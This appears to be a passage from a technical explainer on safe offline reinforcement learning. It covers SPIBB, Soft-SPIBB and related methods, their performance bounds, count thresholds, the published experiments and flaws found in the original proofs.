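Here "rare" refers to the bootstrapped actions in s′ and "common" to all the others. The middle term is the contribution of the rare actions, whose probabilities are copied from the baseline. The last term multiplies the baseline's total probability for the common actions by the highest value among them. Ordinary Q-learning would use r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over every action.

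If a transition with no reward leads to the four-action state and γ = 0.9, the SPIBB target is 0.9 × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.477. The ordinary target is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and it depends entirely on the action with two records.

In problems with finitely many states and actions, these updates have a single fixed point, which equals the Q values of the policy that the model-based version finds. They match because averaging over the log weights the next states as the estimated model does. If a state-action pair has 50 records, of which 30 lead to one state and 20 to another, both methods weight those states by 0.6 and 0.4. The fixed point is unique because each round of updates multiplies the gap between any two sets of Q values by at most γ.

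A state-action pair with no records has no targets to average, and the proof leaves its value undefined. An implementation must still handle such pairs, since the baseline may take those actions. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) disables them in the estimated model. For Basic RL, Laroche and colleagues gave unseen pairs the lowest possible value, after finding that the highest possible value led to terrible policies.

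The target also allows a neural network to replace the table of Q values, but the equality with the model-based version then no longer holds exactly.

### The gridworld experiment

The main test in the 2019 paper uses a 5×5 grid. An agent starts in the bottom left corner and earns a reward of 1 on reaching the top right corner. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.75, in the opposite direction with probability 0.05, and to each side with probability 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.95, the optimal return of 0.6 corresponds to reaching the goal in about 10 moves, and the baseline's return of 0.4 to about 18.

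In each of the 100,000 repetitions, Laroche and colleagues trained every algorithm on logs of 10 to 10,000 trajectories. They compared the two SPIBB versions with Basic RL, RaMDP, HCPI and Robust MDP, which picks the policy with the best worst-case return over the plausible set. HCPI trained a policy on part of the log and mixed it with the baseline in several proportions. It then used the rest of the log to pick the mixture with the highest lower bound on return.

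Laroche and colleagues gave the competing algorithms some help by trying many settings for each one in the simulator and reporting the best. These settings were far from what the theory prescribes. HCPI did best with a confidence level of 10%. For RaMDP, the theory requires a penalty factor κ of about 100 in an environment where no return exceeds 1, but the best value found was 0.003. RaMDP and Robust MDP are also supposed to return the baseline whenever a safety test fails. The test failed every time, so the paper shows their results without it.

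RaMDP and Π≤b-SPIBB had the highest average return, with Πb-SPIBB close behind. Basic RL stayed well below the optimum. HCPI was more cautious than Basic RL on small logs and slightly better on large ones. Robust MDP did worse than Basic RL because it learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where the log had the most records and the outcome was most certain, instead of going to the goal.

On 1%-CVaR, RaMDP lost its lead and fell below the baseline on small logs, while Π≤b-SPIBB stayed above the baseline throughout. Πb-SPIBB was again slightly behind, and HCPI was nearly safe. Basic RL did badly, and Robust MDP scored too low to appear on the graph.

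SPIBB was also much less sensitive to its setting than RaMDP. Laroche and colleagues tried thresholds from 5 to 100, and the only failures were small and occurred when Πb-SPIBB used a low threshold with logs of 10 trajectories. Higher thresholds made both versions more cautious, but with a threshold of 20 they still came close to the optimum on large logs. RaMDP worked well only near κ = 0.003. At 0.002 it behaved like Basic RL, and at 0.004 it avoided the goal. For a company that can't tune settings in a simulator, SPIBB's lower sensitivity may be a bigger advantage than its scores.

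### Why large logs did not rescue plain offline RL

Basic RL's average return did not rise steadily with the size of the log, even in a world of only 25 cells and 4 actions. This is because the baseline takes some actions so rarely that even a large log may contain only one or two records of them.

Because actions sometimes slip, a single record can mislead the new policy. Suppose the agent should move right. The action "left" moves it right 5% of the time, and "up" and "down" each do so 10% of the time. If the log contains one record of each of these three actions, the probability that at least one of them moved the agent right is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.23. The estimated model then assigns that action a 100% chance of moving right, which is higher than the correct action's 75% success rate. If that action was "left", the new policy moves the agent away from the goal 75% of the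 time.

More data can even make this worse for a while. If the baseline chooses an action in 0.1% of visits to a state, the probability that the log contains exactly one or two records of that action is about 10% after 100 visits, 55% after 1,000 and 0.3% after 10,000. Early on, the action usually has no records, and Basic RL avoids it because unseen state-action pairs start with the lowest possible value. As the log grows, the action acquires a record or two, and Basic RL can then choose it. In a grid with many actions of different rarity, some will nearly always have only one or two records.

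Basic RL did improve steadily with more data on the logs of uniformly random actions, where no action was rare. If the log came from the baseline itself and the threshold were 10, SPIBB would keep copying the baseline's small probability for the action above until the state had been visited about 10,000 times, by which time the risky stage is over.

### Random problems with weak and strong baselines

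A single gridworld could favour one algorithm by accident, so Laroche and colleagues also generated a new problem for every repetition. Each problem had 50 states (an appendix says 25) and 4 actions, and every action could lead to four next states. Only one state gave a reward, and they chose the one hardest to reach from the start. The logs ranged from 10 to 2,000 trajectories, and the SPIBB versions used a threshold of 10. The 2019 paper *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* also uses a threshold of 10, describing it as the best compromise.

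The experiment also varied the quality of the baseline, on a scale from 0 (random behaviour) to 1 (optimal behaviour). Each baseline started as a softened version of the optimal policy. The procedure then repeatedly picked a random state and moved a probability of 0.1 from the best action to another one, until the policy's return dropped to the target.

With a weak baseline, at 0.1 on this scale, SPIBB was too cautious. Basic RL and RaMDP had the best averages and were also the safest. Almost any policy learned from data beats a nearly random baseline, so copying that baseline where records are scarce mostly preserves its mistakes. The SPIBB versions caught up on larger logs.

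With a strong baseline (0.9), Π≤b-SPIBB had the best average, followed by RaMDP, Πb-SPIBB and Basic RL. The averages were similar, but only the two SPIBB versions were safe on 1%-CVaR. "Safe" here allows a small loss, as the theory does.

RaMDP was unsafe when the baseline was good or the log was small, while Π≤b-SPIBB was safe across all baselines and log sizes. With a strong baseline, however, lowering the threshold too far made Π≤b-SPIBB slightly unsafe as well. SPIBB is therefore most useful to an organisation whose current policy is good, since it has more to lose and less to gain from a change. If the current policy is close to random, plain offline RL may be better.

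More recently, Galesloot and colleagues got weaker results with SPIBB on small logs. They ran it 1,000 times on each of four problems, with thresholds of 3 or 7 and a baseline estimated from the log. In Frozen Lake, where the agent must cross a grid without falling into holes, SPIBB trained on small logs failed to reach the goal and still took unsafe actions, partly because it copies the baseline's dangerous actions along with its sensible ones. Low thresholds and errors in the estimated baseline may also have contributed, so these results do not contradict those of 2019.

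### What the caution costs

SPIBB counts the records for each state-action pair separately, even when the pairs are clearly related. In the gridworld, the chance of slipping is the same in every cell, yet 1,000 records of moving right in one cell do not count toward the threshold for moving right in the next.

Engelen and colleagues measured how much data this wastes. Their variant requires the user to specify in advance which pairs share the same probabilities, but not the probabilities themselves. It then pools the records of those pairs, both to estimate the transitions and to compare the count with the threshold. If all 100 pairs in a grid of 25 cells shared one slip distribution, 200 records would be enough to meet a threshold of 200, whereas plain SPIBB would need 200 for each pair, or 20,000 in total. In their gridworld experiment, with a threshold of 200 and 1,024 repetitions, pooling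 cut the data needed by a factor of more than 100.

They also remove some actions before looking at any data. If the worst possible outcome of one action is better than the best possible outcome of another, no optimal policy takes the second action. Identifying these actions requires knowing the rewards and which transitions are possible, but not the transition probabilities. Removing them reduced the data needed about a hundredfold in two of the five test problems, the Taxi and Pac-Man games, and made no difference in the other three.

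With pooling, one wrong estimate affects many states at once. In three of the five problems, some runs did worse than the baseline, and the losses were larger with pooling than with plain SPIBB. In a biased game of rock-paper-scissors, raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 suppressed the losses while keeping the gain in data efficiency.

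## Setting the count threshold and computing the guarantee

In the experiments described so far, researchers picked the count threshold by trying several values in a simulator. The theory lets them instead compute it directly from the loss ζ and failure probability δ they are willing to accept. Even for a problem with 25 states, the computed threshold can be tens of millions of records per state-action pair.

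### The SPIBB bound

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy found by Πb-SPIBB performs at most ζ worse than the baseline, where

ζ = (4·V_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (2 / N∧) · ln( 2·|S|·|A|·2^|S| / δ ) ) − [ ρ(π, M̂) − ρ(π_b, M̂) ]

V_max bounds the absolute value of the expected return, and M̂ is the estimated model. The logarithm belongs under the root, as in the proof in the paper's appendix. The first term covers estimation error. The bracket is the new policy's gain over the baseline in the estimated model, and the convergence result implies that it is never negative. If the gain exceeds the first term, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees a real improvement.

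The gain is known only after training. To choose a threshold beforehand, one can cautiously set the gain to zero and solve for N∧:

N∧ = ( 32·V_max² / (ζ²·(1 − γ)²) ) · ln( 2·|S|·|A|·2^|S| / δ )

An earlier result by Petrik and colleagues for plain offline RL leads to a similar formula, with 8 in place of 32, but it requires every state-action pair to reach that count. In SPIBB, the user can raise N∧ freely, but a higher value leaves more of the baseline unchanged.

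### Why the bound holds

The proof starts by bounding the error in the estimated transition probabilities of each state-action pair by a margin e(s, a), which shrinks as the pair's records accumulate. For pairs with at least N∧ records, the margin is at most ε = √((2/N∧) · ln(2·|S|·|A|·2^|S|/δ)). By the union bound, the errors for all of these pairs are within ε at once with probability at least 1 − δ.

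The next step turns errors in probabilities into errors in returns. Suppose we evaluate one policy in two models that differ by at most ε at every state-action pair. In a single step, the differences in rewards and next states together change the value by at most 2εV_max. This error recurs at every later step, discounted each time, so the total is at most 2εV_max · (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2εV_max/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95, the sum in brackets is 20. The estimated model may overestimate the new policy's value and underestimate the baseline's, each by up to this amount, which gives the factor of 4 in the bound. Laroche and colleagues suspect that a factor of 2 would be enough, which would cut the number of records required to a quarter, but they have not proved it.

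Since the margin limits the error for every policy simultaneously, it does not matter that the algorithm chose its policy with the same data.

The proof still holds when a pair has only two records and the margin rules out nothing, because it folds the baseline's rare actions into the long step that began with a well-sampled action, as the convergence proof does. Suppose the log has 60 records of couriers holding a parcel until evening, and a few of those parcels then went out on a rare evening call. The company needs to know where held parcels end up when couriers behave as usual in the evening, which it has 60 examples of, but not how often evening calls succeed. The new policy copies the couriers' evening behaviour exactly, so the examples remain valid for it.

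The proof bounds the error in the outcomes of long steps as counted in the log, but the algorithm builds those steps from single transitions in the estimated model and the baseline's exact probabilities. The two estimates differ somewhat on a finite log, and the proof does not address this difference.

For a fixed V_max, ζ grows in proportion to the horizon 1/(1 − γ), and the required number of records grows with the square of the horizon. By contrast, Laroche and colleagues cite a result that the data requirement grows exponentially with the horizon for methods such as HCPI, which reweight logged returns to estimate how a new policy would have performed.

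### What the bound gives in a small problem

For a problem about the size of the gridworld, with 25 states, 4 actions, V_max = 1, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.1, the logarithm is 24.9 and the factor in front of the root is 80. With a threshold of 10, ε is 2.23 and the first term of ζ is about 179. Returns lie between −1 and 1, so no loss can exceed 2, and subtracting the gain from the first term makes no practical difference. In the gridworld itself, the baseline earns 0.4 and no return is negative, so any ζ of 0.4 or more is uninformative.

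The first term drops to 2 at about 80,000 records per pair and to 0.4 at about 2 million. Reaching 0.1 takes about 32 million per pair, or 3.2 billion records in total if the algorithm must be free to change all 100 pairs. If the new policy beat the baseline by as much as 0.2 in the estimated model, a threshold of 8 million would be enough to guarantee no loss.

Halving ζ for greater precision quadruples the number of records required, while lowering the failure probability δ from 0.1 to 0.001 adds only 18%. A company that cannot collect enough records therefore reduces the requirement only slightly by accepting a higher failure probability.

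### Tighter bounds from yes-or-no questions

The term 2^|S| covers the case where an action could lead to any state. It makes the logarithm, and therefore the threshold, grow in proportion to the number of states. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) avoids this term by rewriting every transition as a series of steps with two possible outcomes each.

Suppose that after an evening call, the parcel is delivered with probability 0.3, taken by a neighbour with probability 0.2, and sent back to the sender with probability 0.5. In the rewritten process, the parcel is still delivered with probability 0.3 in the first step. Otherwise the process moves to an auxiliary state, where the neighbour takes the parcel with probability 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, and it is otherwise sent back. The overall chance that the neighbour takes it is still 0.7 × (0.2/0.7) = 0.2. Auxiliary states involve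 no choice, reward or discounting, so every policy keeps the same return. The log is converted in the same way, so a record of a parcel being sent back becomes two records, one showing that it wasn't delivered and one showing that the neighbour didn't take it.

Every action now has at most two immediate outcomes, so 2^|S| shrinks to 4. In exchange, the number of states grows to at most |S|²|A|. This gives the *two-successor bound*:

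ζ = (4·V_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (2 / N∧) · ln( 8·|S|²·|A|² / δ ) ) − gain

It improves on the 2019 bound whenever 2^|S| exceeds 4·|S|·|A|, which with 4 actions means 7 or more states. Allowing three outcomes per question would give the same formula, but allowing only two lets us calculate the margin more exactly.

If n answers include k "yes", and every probability of "yes" was equally plausible beforehand, the probability follows a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. The margin is the width of an interval that contains it with probability 1 − δ_T, where δ_T = δ/(|S|²|A|²) is the share of the failure probability for one question. The interval is widest when half the answers are "yes", so the *beta bound* assumes that case:

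ζ = (4·V_max / (1 − γ)) · ( 1 − 2·I⁻¹( N∧/2 + 1, N∧/2 + 1 ) ) − gain

Here I⁻¹(a, b) is the point below which a beta distribution with parameters a and b has probability δ_T/2. (The theorem omits the 2 before I⁻¹, but the paper's overview of the bounds includes it.) N∧ has no closed-form expression, but a binary search finds it quickly.

The table applies the three formulas with 4 actions, V_max = 1, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and no gain.

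| | 2019 bound | Two-successor bound | Beta bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ζ at a threshold of 10, 25 states | 179 | 132 | 72 |
| Records per pair for ζ = 0.1, 25 states | 31.9 million | 17.4 million | 12.5 million |
| The same, 100 states | 100 million | 20.9 million | 15.9 million |
| The same, 1,000 states | 902 million | 26.8 million | 21.6 million |

The formulas from Wienhöft and colleagues show that, at around a hundred states, the two-successor bound reduces the required number of records by a factor of 4.8 and the beta bound by a factor of 6.3. The two-successor bound reaches a factor of 10 only at about 250 states, not at around a hundred as they write. Their broader point holds, since the old requirement grows linearly with the number of states and the new ones only logarithmically. They also say that more than 10 million records per pair is infeasible in practice.

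The proof treats the later questions in each series like rare actions copied from the baseline, and applies the two-outcome margin only to the opening question. In SPIBB's original proof, copied actions become part of a long step, which can end in more than two states. The newer proof doesn't justify using a two-outcome margin for such a step, so the smaller numbers may be less well supported than the 2019 ones.

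The rewriting is used only in the analysis, and the algorithm stays the same. To test the effect, Wienhöft and colleagues chose a threshold for SPIBB, computed the resulting ζ, and found the lower thresholds that the new bounds allow for the same ζ. They then ran SPIBB with all three thresholds, 1,000 times for each log size. The test problems were the 25-cell gridworld, a 25-state river game called Wet Chicken, and Resource Gathering, a 376-state game in which a player collects gems and gold while avoiding enemies. With δ = 0.1, the two-successor formula would lower a threshold of 100 to about 55 in the gridworld and 7 in Resource Gathering.

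The lower thresholds let SPIBB improve on the baseline with less data in all three problems. In the gridworld, SPIBB needed a log about half as large with the threshold from the beta bound as with the original threshold. Across the problems, the reduction in log size roughly matched the reduction in the threshold. Plain offline RL again performed far below the baseline in its worst runs.

These experiments support using lower thresholds more than they support the guarantee. In the gridworld, the 2019 bound gives a ζ of about 56 at a threshold of 100, so the guarantee is already vacuous, and it remains vacuous if the threshold is lowered while ζ stays the same.

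### Pooling records with known structure

Another way to reach a high threshold is to count more records towards it. Simão and Spaan (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping in Factored Environments*, apply SPIBB to *factored* models, where several variables describe the state and the next value of each variable depends on only a few of the others. Suppose the courier company distinguishes 5 kinds of address, 4 times of day and 3 numbers of failed attempts, which makes 60 states. If the outcome of a call depends only on the address and the time, the company can estimate it for 20 combinations instead of 60, with three times as many records for each on average. Their companion paper from the same year covers learning these dependencies from data.

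The parametric method of Engelen and colleagues, which cut the data requirement more than a hundredfold in the gridworld, works with labels instead of variables. The user labels each transition with a symbol or formula, such as p for moving in the intended direction and (1 − p)/3 for each of the other directions. Pairs with the same set of labels then share one count, and the estimated probability of a transition becomes

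(records of all transitions with this label) / (records of all pairs with this set of labels)

where the transitions in the numerator come from those same pairs. Because pooling merges repetitions of the same random experiment, Engelen and colleagues argue that SPIBB's correctness proof carries over unchanged. In the gridworld, the 12.5 million records from the beta bound then become a total for all pairs. At about 18 moves per trajectory, that is roughly 700,000 trajectories, still 70 times the largest log in the 2019 experiments.

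The method pools two pairs only if all their labels match. If an evening call and a morning call have the same chance of delivery but differ in their other possible outcomes, their records stay separate. Engelen and colleagues also tried to use the shared symbols to identify more actions that no optimal policy takes. One solver took six hours to establish that the method could not remove a particular state-action pair from the gridworld, and another had not finished after twelve.

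Engelen and colleagues point out that even the runs that fell below the baseline lost no more than ζ, but this is weak reassurance because ζ is so large. In their 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors, each round is worth between −1 and 1, so two policies can differ by at most 40 points. With δ = 0.05 and a threshold of 200, ζ is 41.36, more than any policy could lose. A threshold of 1,000 lowers ζ to 19.09, which excludes some outcomes but still allows a loss of almost a point per round. In the Taxi problem, ζ is about 2,895.

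### Testing whether provable bounds can be informative

Scholl and colleagues reversed the usual procedure. They first configured each algorithm to give a meaningful bound, then checked whether it still learned anything. They used Wet Chicken, in which a boat earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall but returns to the start if it goes over. The baseline had a return of 29.5, and they wanted a guarantee of at least 21.5. Uniformly random actions earn 20.7 and the optimal policy earns 43.1, so a new policy could meet this guarantee and still be barely better than random.

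Scholl and colleagues left Πb-SPIBB out of the experiment because they judged that it would return the baseline unless the log held far more than 10 million records. With 25 states, 5 actions, V_max = 20, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, the 2019 formula gives a threshold of about 2.07 million. They print 1,832,114, which corresponds to δ = 0.95. The later bounds would lower the threshold to about 1.2 million and 870,000, which would hardly have changed their decision.

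The two remaining algorithms were Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB and DUIPI. Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB is a provably safe variant of SPIBB that limits the total deviation from the baseline. DUIPI estimates the variance of every action value and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from that value. The table shows the 1%-CVaR over 10,000 runs, followed by the guaranteed return. "Variance-based" refers to a version of Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB whose error margin shrinks when the logged returns vary little.

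| Algorithm | 10,000 steps in the log | 100,000 steps | 500,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | 29.7 / 21.5 | 30.4 / 21.5 | 31.4 / 21.5 | 32.1 / 21.5 |
| The same, variance-based | 29.7 / 21.5 | 30.9 / 21.5 | 33.7 / 21.5 | 35.4 / 21.5 |
| DUIPI | 29.7 / 26.5 | 30.1 / 29.5 | 37.7 / 37.2 | 38.0 / 37.6 |

DUIPI's bound becomes useful with enough data, matching the baseline's return at 100,000 steps and clearly exceeding it at 500,000. But DUIPI is the least rigorous of the three methods, because it approximates how errors spread from one value to the next, ignores correlations between them, and assumes that the values follow a normal distribution. On logs of up to 50,000 steps, it only reproduced the baseline without its random actions.

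The fully proved bound was safe but too loose to be very useful. Tightening the bound from 21.5 to 25.5 lowered the worst-case performance of the variance-based version from 35.4 to 33.2 on the largest log. Making the failure probability ten times smaller lowered that performance only to 34.9, so raising confidence again reduced performance less than tightening the bound did. All the bounds held in every run, although Scholl and colleagues had set them to hold in at least 99% of runs, which suggests that the bounds are looser than necessary.

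### Choosing a threshold and stating the result

With a log of ordinary size, a threshold computed from any of these bounds makes SPIBB return the baseline, so a useful threshold has to come from elsewhere. Choosing the threshold that gives the highest estimated return doesn't work either. A lower threshold gives the algorithm more policies to choose from, which never lowers the estimated return of the best one, so this rule would lead back to plain offline RL.

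The company would do better to start with the table of counts. For each candidate threshold, it can count the states where at least two actions have counts above the threshold, since Πb-SPIBB can change the policy only in those states. If a threshold of 50 leaves nearly as many of these states as a threshold of 10, the extra caution gives up little potential improvement.

Sampling error is a rough guide to how low the threshold can go. If two actions succeed 50% and 60% of the time, the worse one looks better about a third of the time with 10 records of each, and about 8% of the time with 100. Choosing the worse one lowers the success rate by only 10 percentage points. If the success rates are 30% and 60%, the chance of confusing the actions is about 8% with only 10 records of each. A low threshold is therefore more acceptable where the actions differ greatly or where a wrong choice does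 little harm. Where the baseline is already good, most changes can only make it worse, which is a reason to set the threshold higher.

Published thresholds give a rough range. Laroche and colleagues mostly report results for thresholds between 5 and 20. Scholl and colleagues used true returns from a simulator to search for the best value, and settled on 10 for random problems and 7 for Wet Chicken. Engelen and colleagues used 200 and 1,000.

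Whatever threshold it chooses, the company should compute ζ after training and compare it with the largest possible loss, which is the baseline's return minus the lowest possible return. If ζ is larger, the theorem still applies but gives no performance guarantee, so the company should not describe the policy as "safe with 90% confidence". It can still say that the new policy keeps the baseline's probability for every action with fewer than N∧ records, which anyone can verify from the log, and that policies built this way rarely did much worse than a good baseline in published simulations. The company would have to test whether the simulation results carry over to its own parcels, since no choice of threshold can establish that.

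## Graded limits on deviation, and penalties on uncertain values

With a threshold of 10, SPIBB treats an action with nine records as unknown and one with ten as fully known. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes replace this cut-off with a gradual limit. Their method, Soft-SPIBB, can change the probability of any action, but changes to actions with few records use more of a fixed allowance.

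### A budget for change in each state

The allowance is a budget ε for each state (unrelated to the margin ε in the SPIBB proof). The new policy π must satisfy

Σ e(s, a) · | π(a | s) − π_b(a | s) | ≤ ε

where the sum runs over the actions and e(s, a) is an error margin that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N(s, a). Moving a probability m from one action to another costs m times the sum of their margins. Within this limit the algorithm picks the policy with the highest estimated value, evaluates it and repeats, as SPIBB does. Πb-SPIBB is the special case where the margin is infinite for bootstrapped actions and ε/2 for the rest. The changes in a state never add up to more than 2, so the well-sampled actions can't exhaust the budget.

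With e = 1/√N and ε = 0.1, the margins in the four-action state used earlier to explain SPIBB are 0.71, 0.13, 0.15 and 0.50. Per unit of probability moved from action 4 to action 3, the estimated value rises by 0.5 and the margin-weighted deviation rises by 0.65, the best ratio of any move. The limit ε therefore allows a move of 0.1/0.65, or about 0.15. Action 4 drops from 0.2 to 0.05, action 3 rises from 0.3 to 0.45, and the state's estimated value rises from 0.49 to 0.57. Πb-SPIBB reached only 0.53 because it had to leave action 4 alone. But this gain is real only if action 4, which has four records, is truly worth less than 0.6.

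Exact-Soft-SPIBB finds the best change in each state by linear programming. Approx-Soft-SPIBB uses a shortcut that takes probability from the action with the lowest estimated value and gives it to the action that offers the largest increase in value per unit of that action's margin. It then subtracts the amount used from the budget and turns to the next-worst action, until the budget runs out or only the best action is left. Because the shortcut could cycle between policies forever, the algorithm accepts a new policy in a state only if it raises the estimated value there.

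Both solvers make the same move in the example. They would differ if the estimate for action 4 were 0.45 instead of 0.1. The shortcut would still move 0.15 of probability from action 4 to action 3, for an estimated gain of 0.02. The exact solver would move 0.12 from action 2 to action 1, for an estimated gain of 0.05. Action 1 has two records, and neither version of SPIBB allows its probability to rise. If its true value is 0.3, the move loses 0.02.

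Nadjahi and colleagues tested both solvers 100,000 times with a strong baseline, on the kind of random problems Laroche and colleagues had used. After constructing each baseline, they added a second goal to the problem so that the baseline was no longer tailored to it. Basic RL and RaMDP had the best averages but were unsafe. Approx-Soft-SPIBB beat both versions of SPIBB on the average and on 1%-CVaR. The exact solver did slightly better than Approx-Soft-SPIBB on average and slightly worse on 1%-CVaR, but it was much slower, so they dropped it. Values of ε between 0.5 and 2 worked best, and performance changed smoothly with ε. The mean of the worst 0.1% of runs fell below the baseline only when the strongest baseline was combined with fewer than 20 trajectories.

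In the simulated helicopter experiment, neural networks were trained 15 times on each of 20 logs. With 10,000 transitions per log, Soft-SPIBB had a mean return of 3.61 over all runs and 2.69 over the worst tenth. The corresponding returns were 3.39 and 2.46 for SPIBB, and 2.30 and 1.59 for the baseline. With 1,000 transitions, Soft-SPIBB and SPIBB had nearly the same mean return, at 2.72 and 2.74. Twenty logs are too few to learn much about how the methods perform on rare bad logs.

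### Where the safety proof fails

Nadjahi and colleagues also claimed a safety guarantee. To get one, they had to bound the error in the estimated value of each state-action pair, which consists of the pair's own margin plus the discounted errors of the pairs that follow. In SPIBB, a single ceiling covers all the margins that matter. Soft-SPIBB has no such ceiling, so the proof assumes that uncertainty does not grow too fast from one step to the next:

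Σ P(s′ | s, a) · π_b(a′ | s′) · e(s′, a′) ≤ c · e(s, a), with c < 1/γ

The left side is the expected margin of the next pair under the baseline. If the assumption holds, each further step multiplies the error by at most γc, which is below 1, so the errors have a finite sum.

Scholl and colleagues showed that the assumption fails in very simple environments. They first published this in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes* (2022) and later added a full proof of their repair and tests of its bound.

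Their counterexample has one starting state with a single action, which leads to each of n end states with equal probability. If n is 4 and the log contains 400 visits to the starting state, each end state has about 100 visits. Apart from a common factor, the margin is 1/√400 = 0.05 at the start and 1/√100 = 0.10 at the end, so it doubles in one step. With γ = 0.95, the assumption allows it to grow by a factor of less than 1.05.

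With n end states, the margin grows by a factor of at least √n. An uneven split of the visits only increases the average margin at the end states. A bigger log does not help, because it shrinks the margins on both sides alike. Two end states are enough to break the assumption whenever γ exceeds 0.71.

Real problems often have this structure. Leaving a parcel in the van may lead to any of several evening situations that rarely arise otherwise, so each situation has fewer records than the decision to leave the parcel there. Scholl and colleagues also checked the assumption on the random problems that Nadjahi and colleagues had used. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no combination of baseline and dataset in which it held for every pair.

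The counterexample refutes the proof but does not exhibit an unsafe policy. It has only one action, so the new policy is identical to the baseline and performs equally well. Soft-SPIBB's safety therefore remains unproved, as does the guarantee that Simão and colleagues derived for Soft-SPIBB with an estimated baseline, which adds an extra loss to the same bound.

The original bound would have been of little use anyway, because one of its terms is (1 + γ) / ((1 − γ)² · (1 − γc)) · ε · V_max. With γ = 0.95 and c = 1, this term is 15,600 · ε · V_max, so the budget ε would have to be about 0.000006 to keep it below a tenth of V_max.

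### The repair: Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB

Nadjahi and colleagues had a second theorem that does not need the assumption. It requires the new policy to be *advantageous*, meaning that in every state it favours actions that look at least as good when the baseline takes over afterwards:

Σ Q̂(s, a) · π(a | s) ≥ Σ Q̂(s, a) · π_b(a | s)

Here Q̂ is an estimate of the baseline's own action values. Soft-SPIBB is guaranteed to satisfy this condition only if it stops after one round of improvement, because later rounds rank actions by the new policy's values. In the random problems, stopping after one round did not make the results safer, and it limited performance on large logs.

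The proof of this theorem also had a gap. It applies Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average of independent numbers, to action values computed from the estimated model, which are not averages of independent numbers. Scholl and colleagues therefore define Q̂(s, a) as the average of the returns logged after each visit to the pair. Their algorithm, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, works like Approx-Soft-SPIBB but also keeps the policy advantageous with respect to this average. It can run for as many rounds as needed.

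With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting policy loses at most

ε · G_max / (1 − γ)

against the baseline, where G_max is the largest possible return in absolute value. The error margin is √( (2/N) · ln( 2·|S|·|A| / δ ) ). It lacks SPIBB's factor of 2^|S| because it bounds one number per pair, not a whole distribution over next states.

The proof uses the fact that the difference in return between two policies equals a sum over the states that the new policy visits. Each visit contributes the change in action probabilities multiplied by the baseline's true action values, discounted by how late the visit comes. Each true value equals the logged average plus an error. The averages contribute a nonnegative amount because the policy is advantageous, and the budget limits the errors' contribution to at most ε · G_max per visit. The discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), which gives the bound.

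The theorem holds only if the returns in each average are independent. When a parcel passes through the same state twice with the same action, the second return is part of the first. The courier company could keep only one visit per parcel, but this would lower the counts. A log without separate episodes is harder to handle. With γ = 0.95, two visits must be about 90 steps apart before the rewards they share carry less than 1% of the weight in the earlier return. Far fewer records may therefore count towards the guarantee than the log contains.

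A meaningful bound also needs a very small budget. In the Wet Chicken tests of the guarantee, an ε of 0.01 limited the loss to 8, on a scale where returns range from 0 to 80. With that ε and δ = 0.01, the policy could shift only 0.11 of probability between two actions with 10,000 records each, and the budget would constrain it until each action had about 810,000 records. This still allows more change than Πb-SPIBB would have with a threshold of two million. The variance-based margin does not help when counts are small. In this problem, it is wider than the standard margin below about 130 records, even if the logged returns do not vary.

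Scholl and colleagues also propose Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, which charges only for increases in probability:

Σ e(s, a) · max(0, π(a | s) − π_b(a | s)) ≤ ε

It relaxes Soft-SPIBB in the same way that Π≤b-SPIBB relaxes Πb-SPIBB, and it has no safety proof either. In the four-action state, a budget of 0.1 is now enough to move all the probability from actions 2 and 4 to action 3, with a little of the budget left over to raise action 1. Action 3 ends up with a probability of almost 0.9, much as under Π≤b-SPIBB, and the risk of wrongly dropping a rare action is the same.

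### Penalising values instead

RaMDP uses the simplest value penalty, subtracting κ/√N(s, a) from each estimated reward. If the penalty applied only in the four-action state, RaMDP would choose action 1 with probability 1 at κ = 0.5, and action 3 with probability 1 at κ = 0.6. Soft-SPIBB would move only a fraction of the probability.

RaMDP penalises the reward at every step, so the penalties also add up along a route. Suppose a reward of 1 lies ten steps away, with 25 records for each step, and the alternative is to wait forever in a state with 400 records and no reward. With γ = 0.95, the route is worth 0.63 − 1.61κ and waiting is worth −κ. The policy takes the route if κ is below 1.04 and waits if κ is above it. Laroche and colleagues saw this kind of abrupt switch in their gridworld. Nadjahi and colleagues found it again in the random problems, where RaMDP's policy no longer headed for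 the goal once κ passed a certain value.

To compute the variances that DUIPI (diagonal approximation of uncertainty incorporating policy iteration) penalises, Schneegass, Hans and Udluft, in *Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, use a standard rule for how errors in several inputs x affect a result f:

Var(f) ≈ Σ (∂f/∂x)² · Var(x)

Each round uses the estimated rewards, estimated transition probabilities and action values from the previous round. After each round, the algorithm ranks actions by Q − ξ · √Var(Q), where the user sets ξ. Two actions with 20 records each can therefore receive different penalties if one has steadier outcomes than the other.

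This form of the rule treats all errors as independent. Suppose an action leads to one of four states with equal probability, and each state's value has a standard error of 0.2. Before discounting, the standard error of their average is 0.1 if the errors are independent, because they partly cancel, but 0.2 if they all come from the same uncertain estimate at a later step. Schneegass and colleagues found that correlations mattered in a problem with 6 states and 2 actions but not in one with 18 states and 4 actions, which is weak evidence for ignoring them in general.

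DUIPI also sometimes chose actions that were not in the log. Scholl and colleagues set the probability of such actions to zero wherever another option was available in that state. This improved the results so much that they used only this version.

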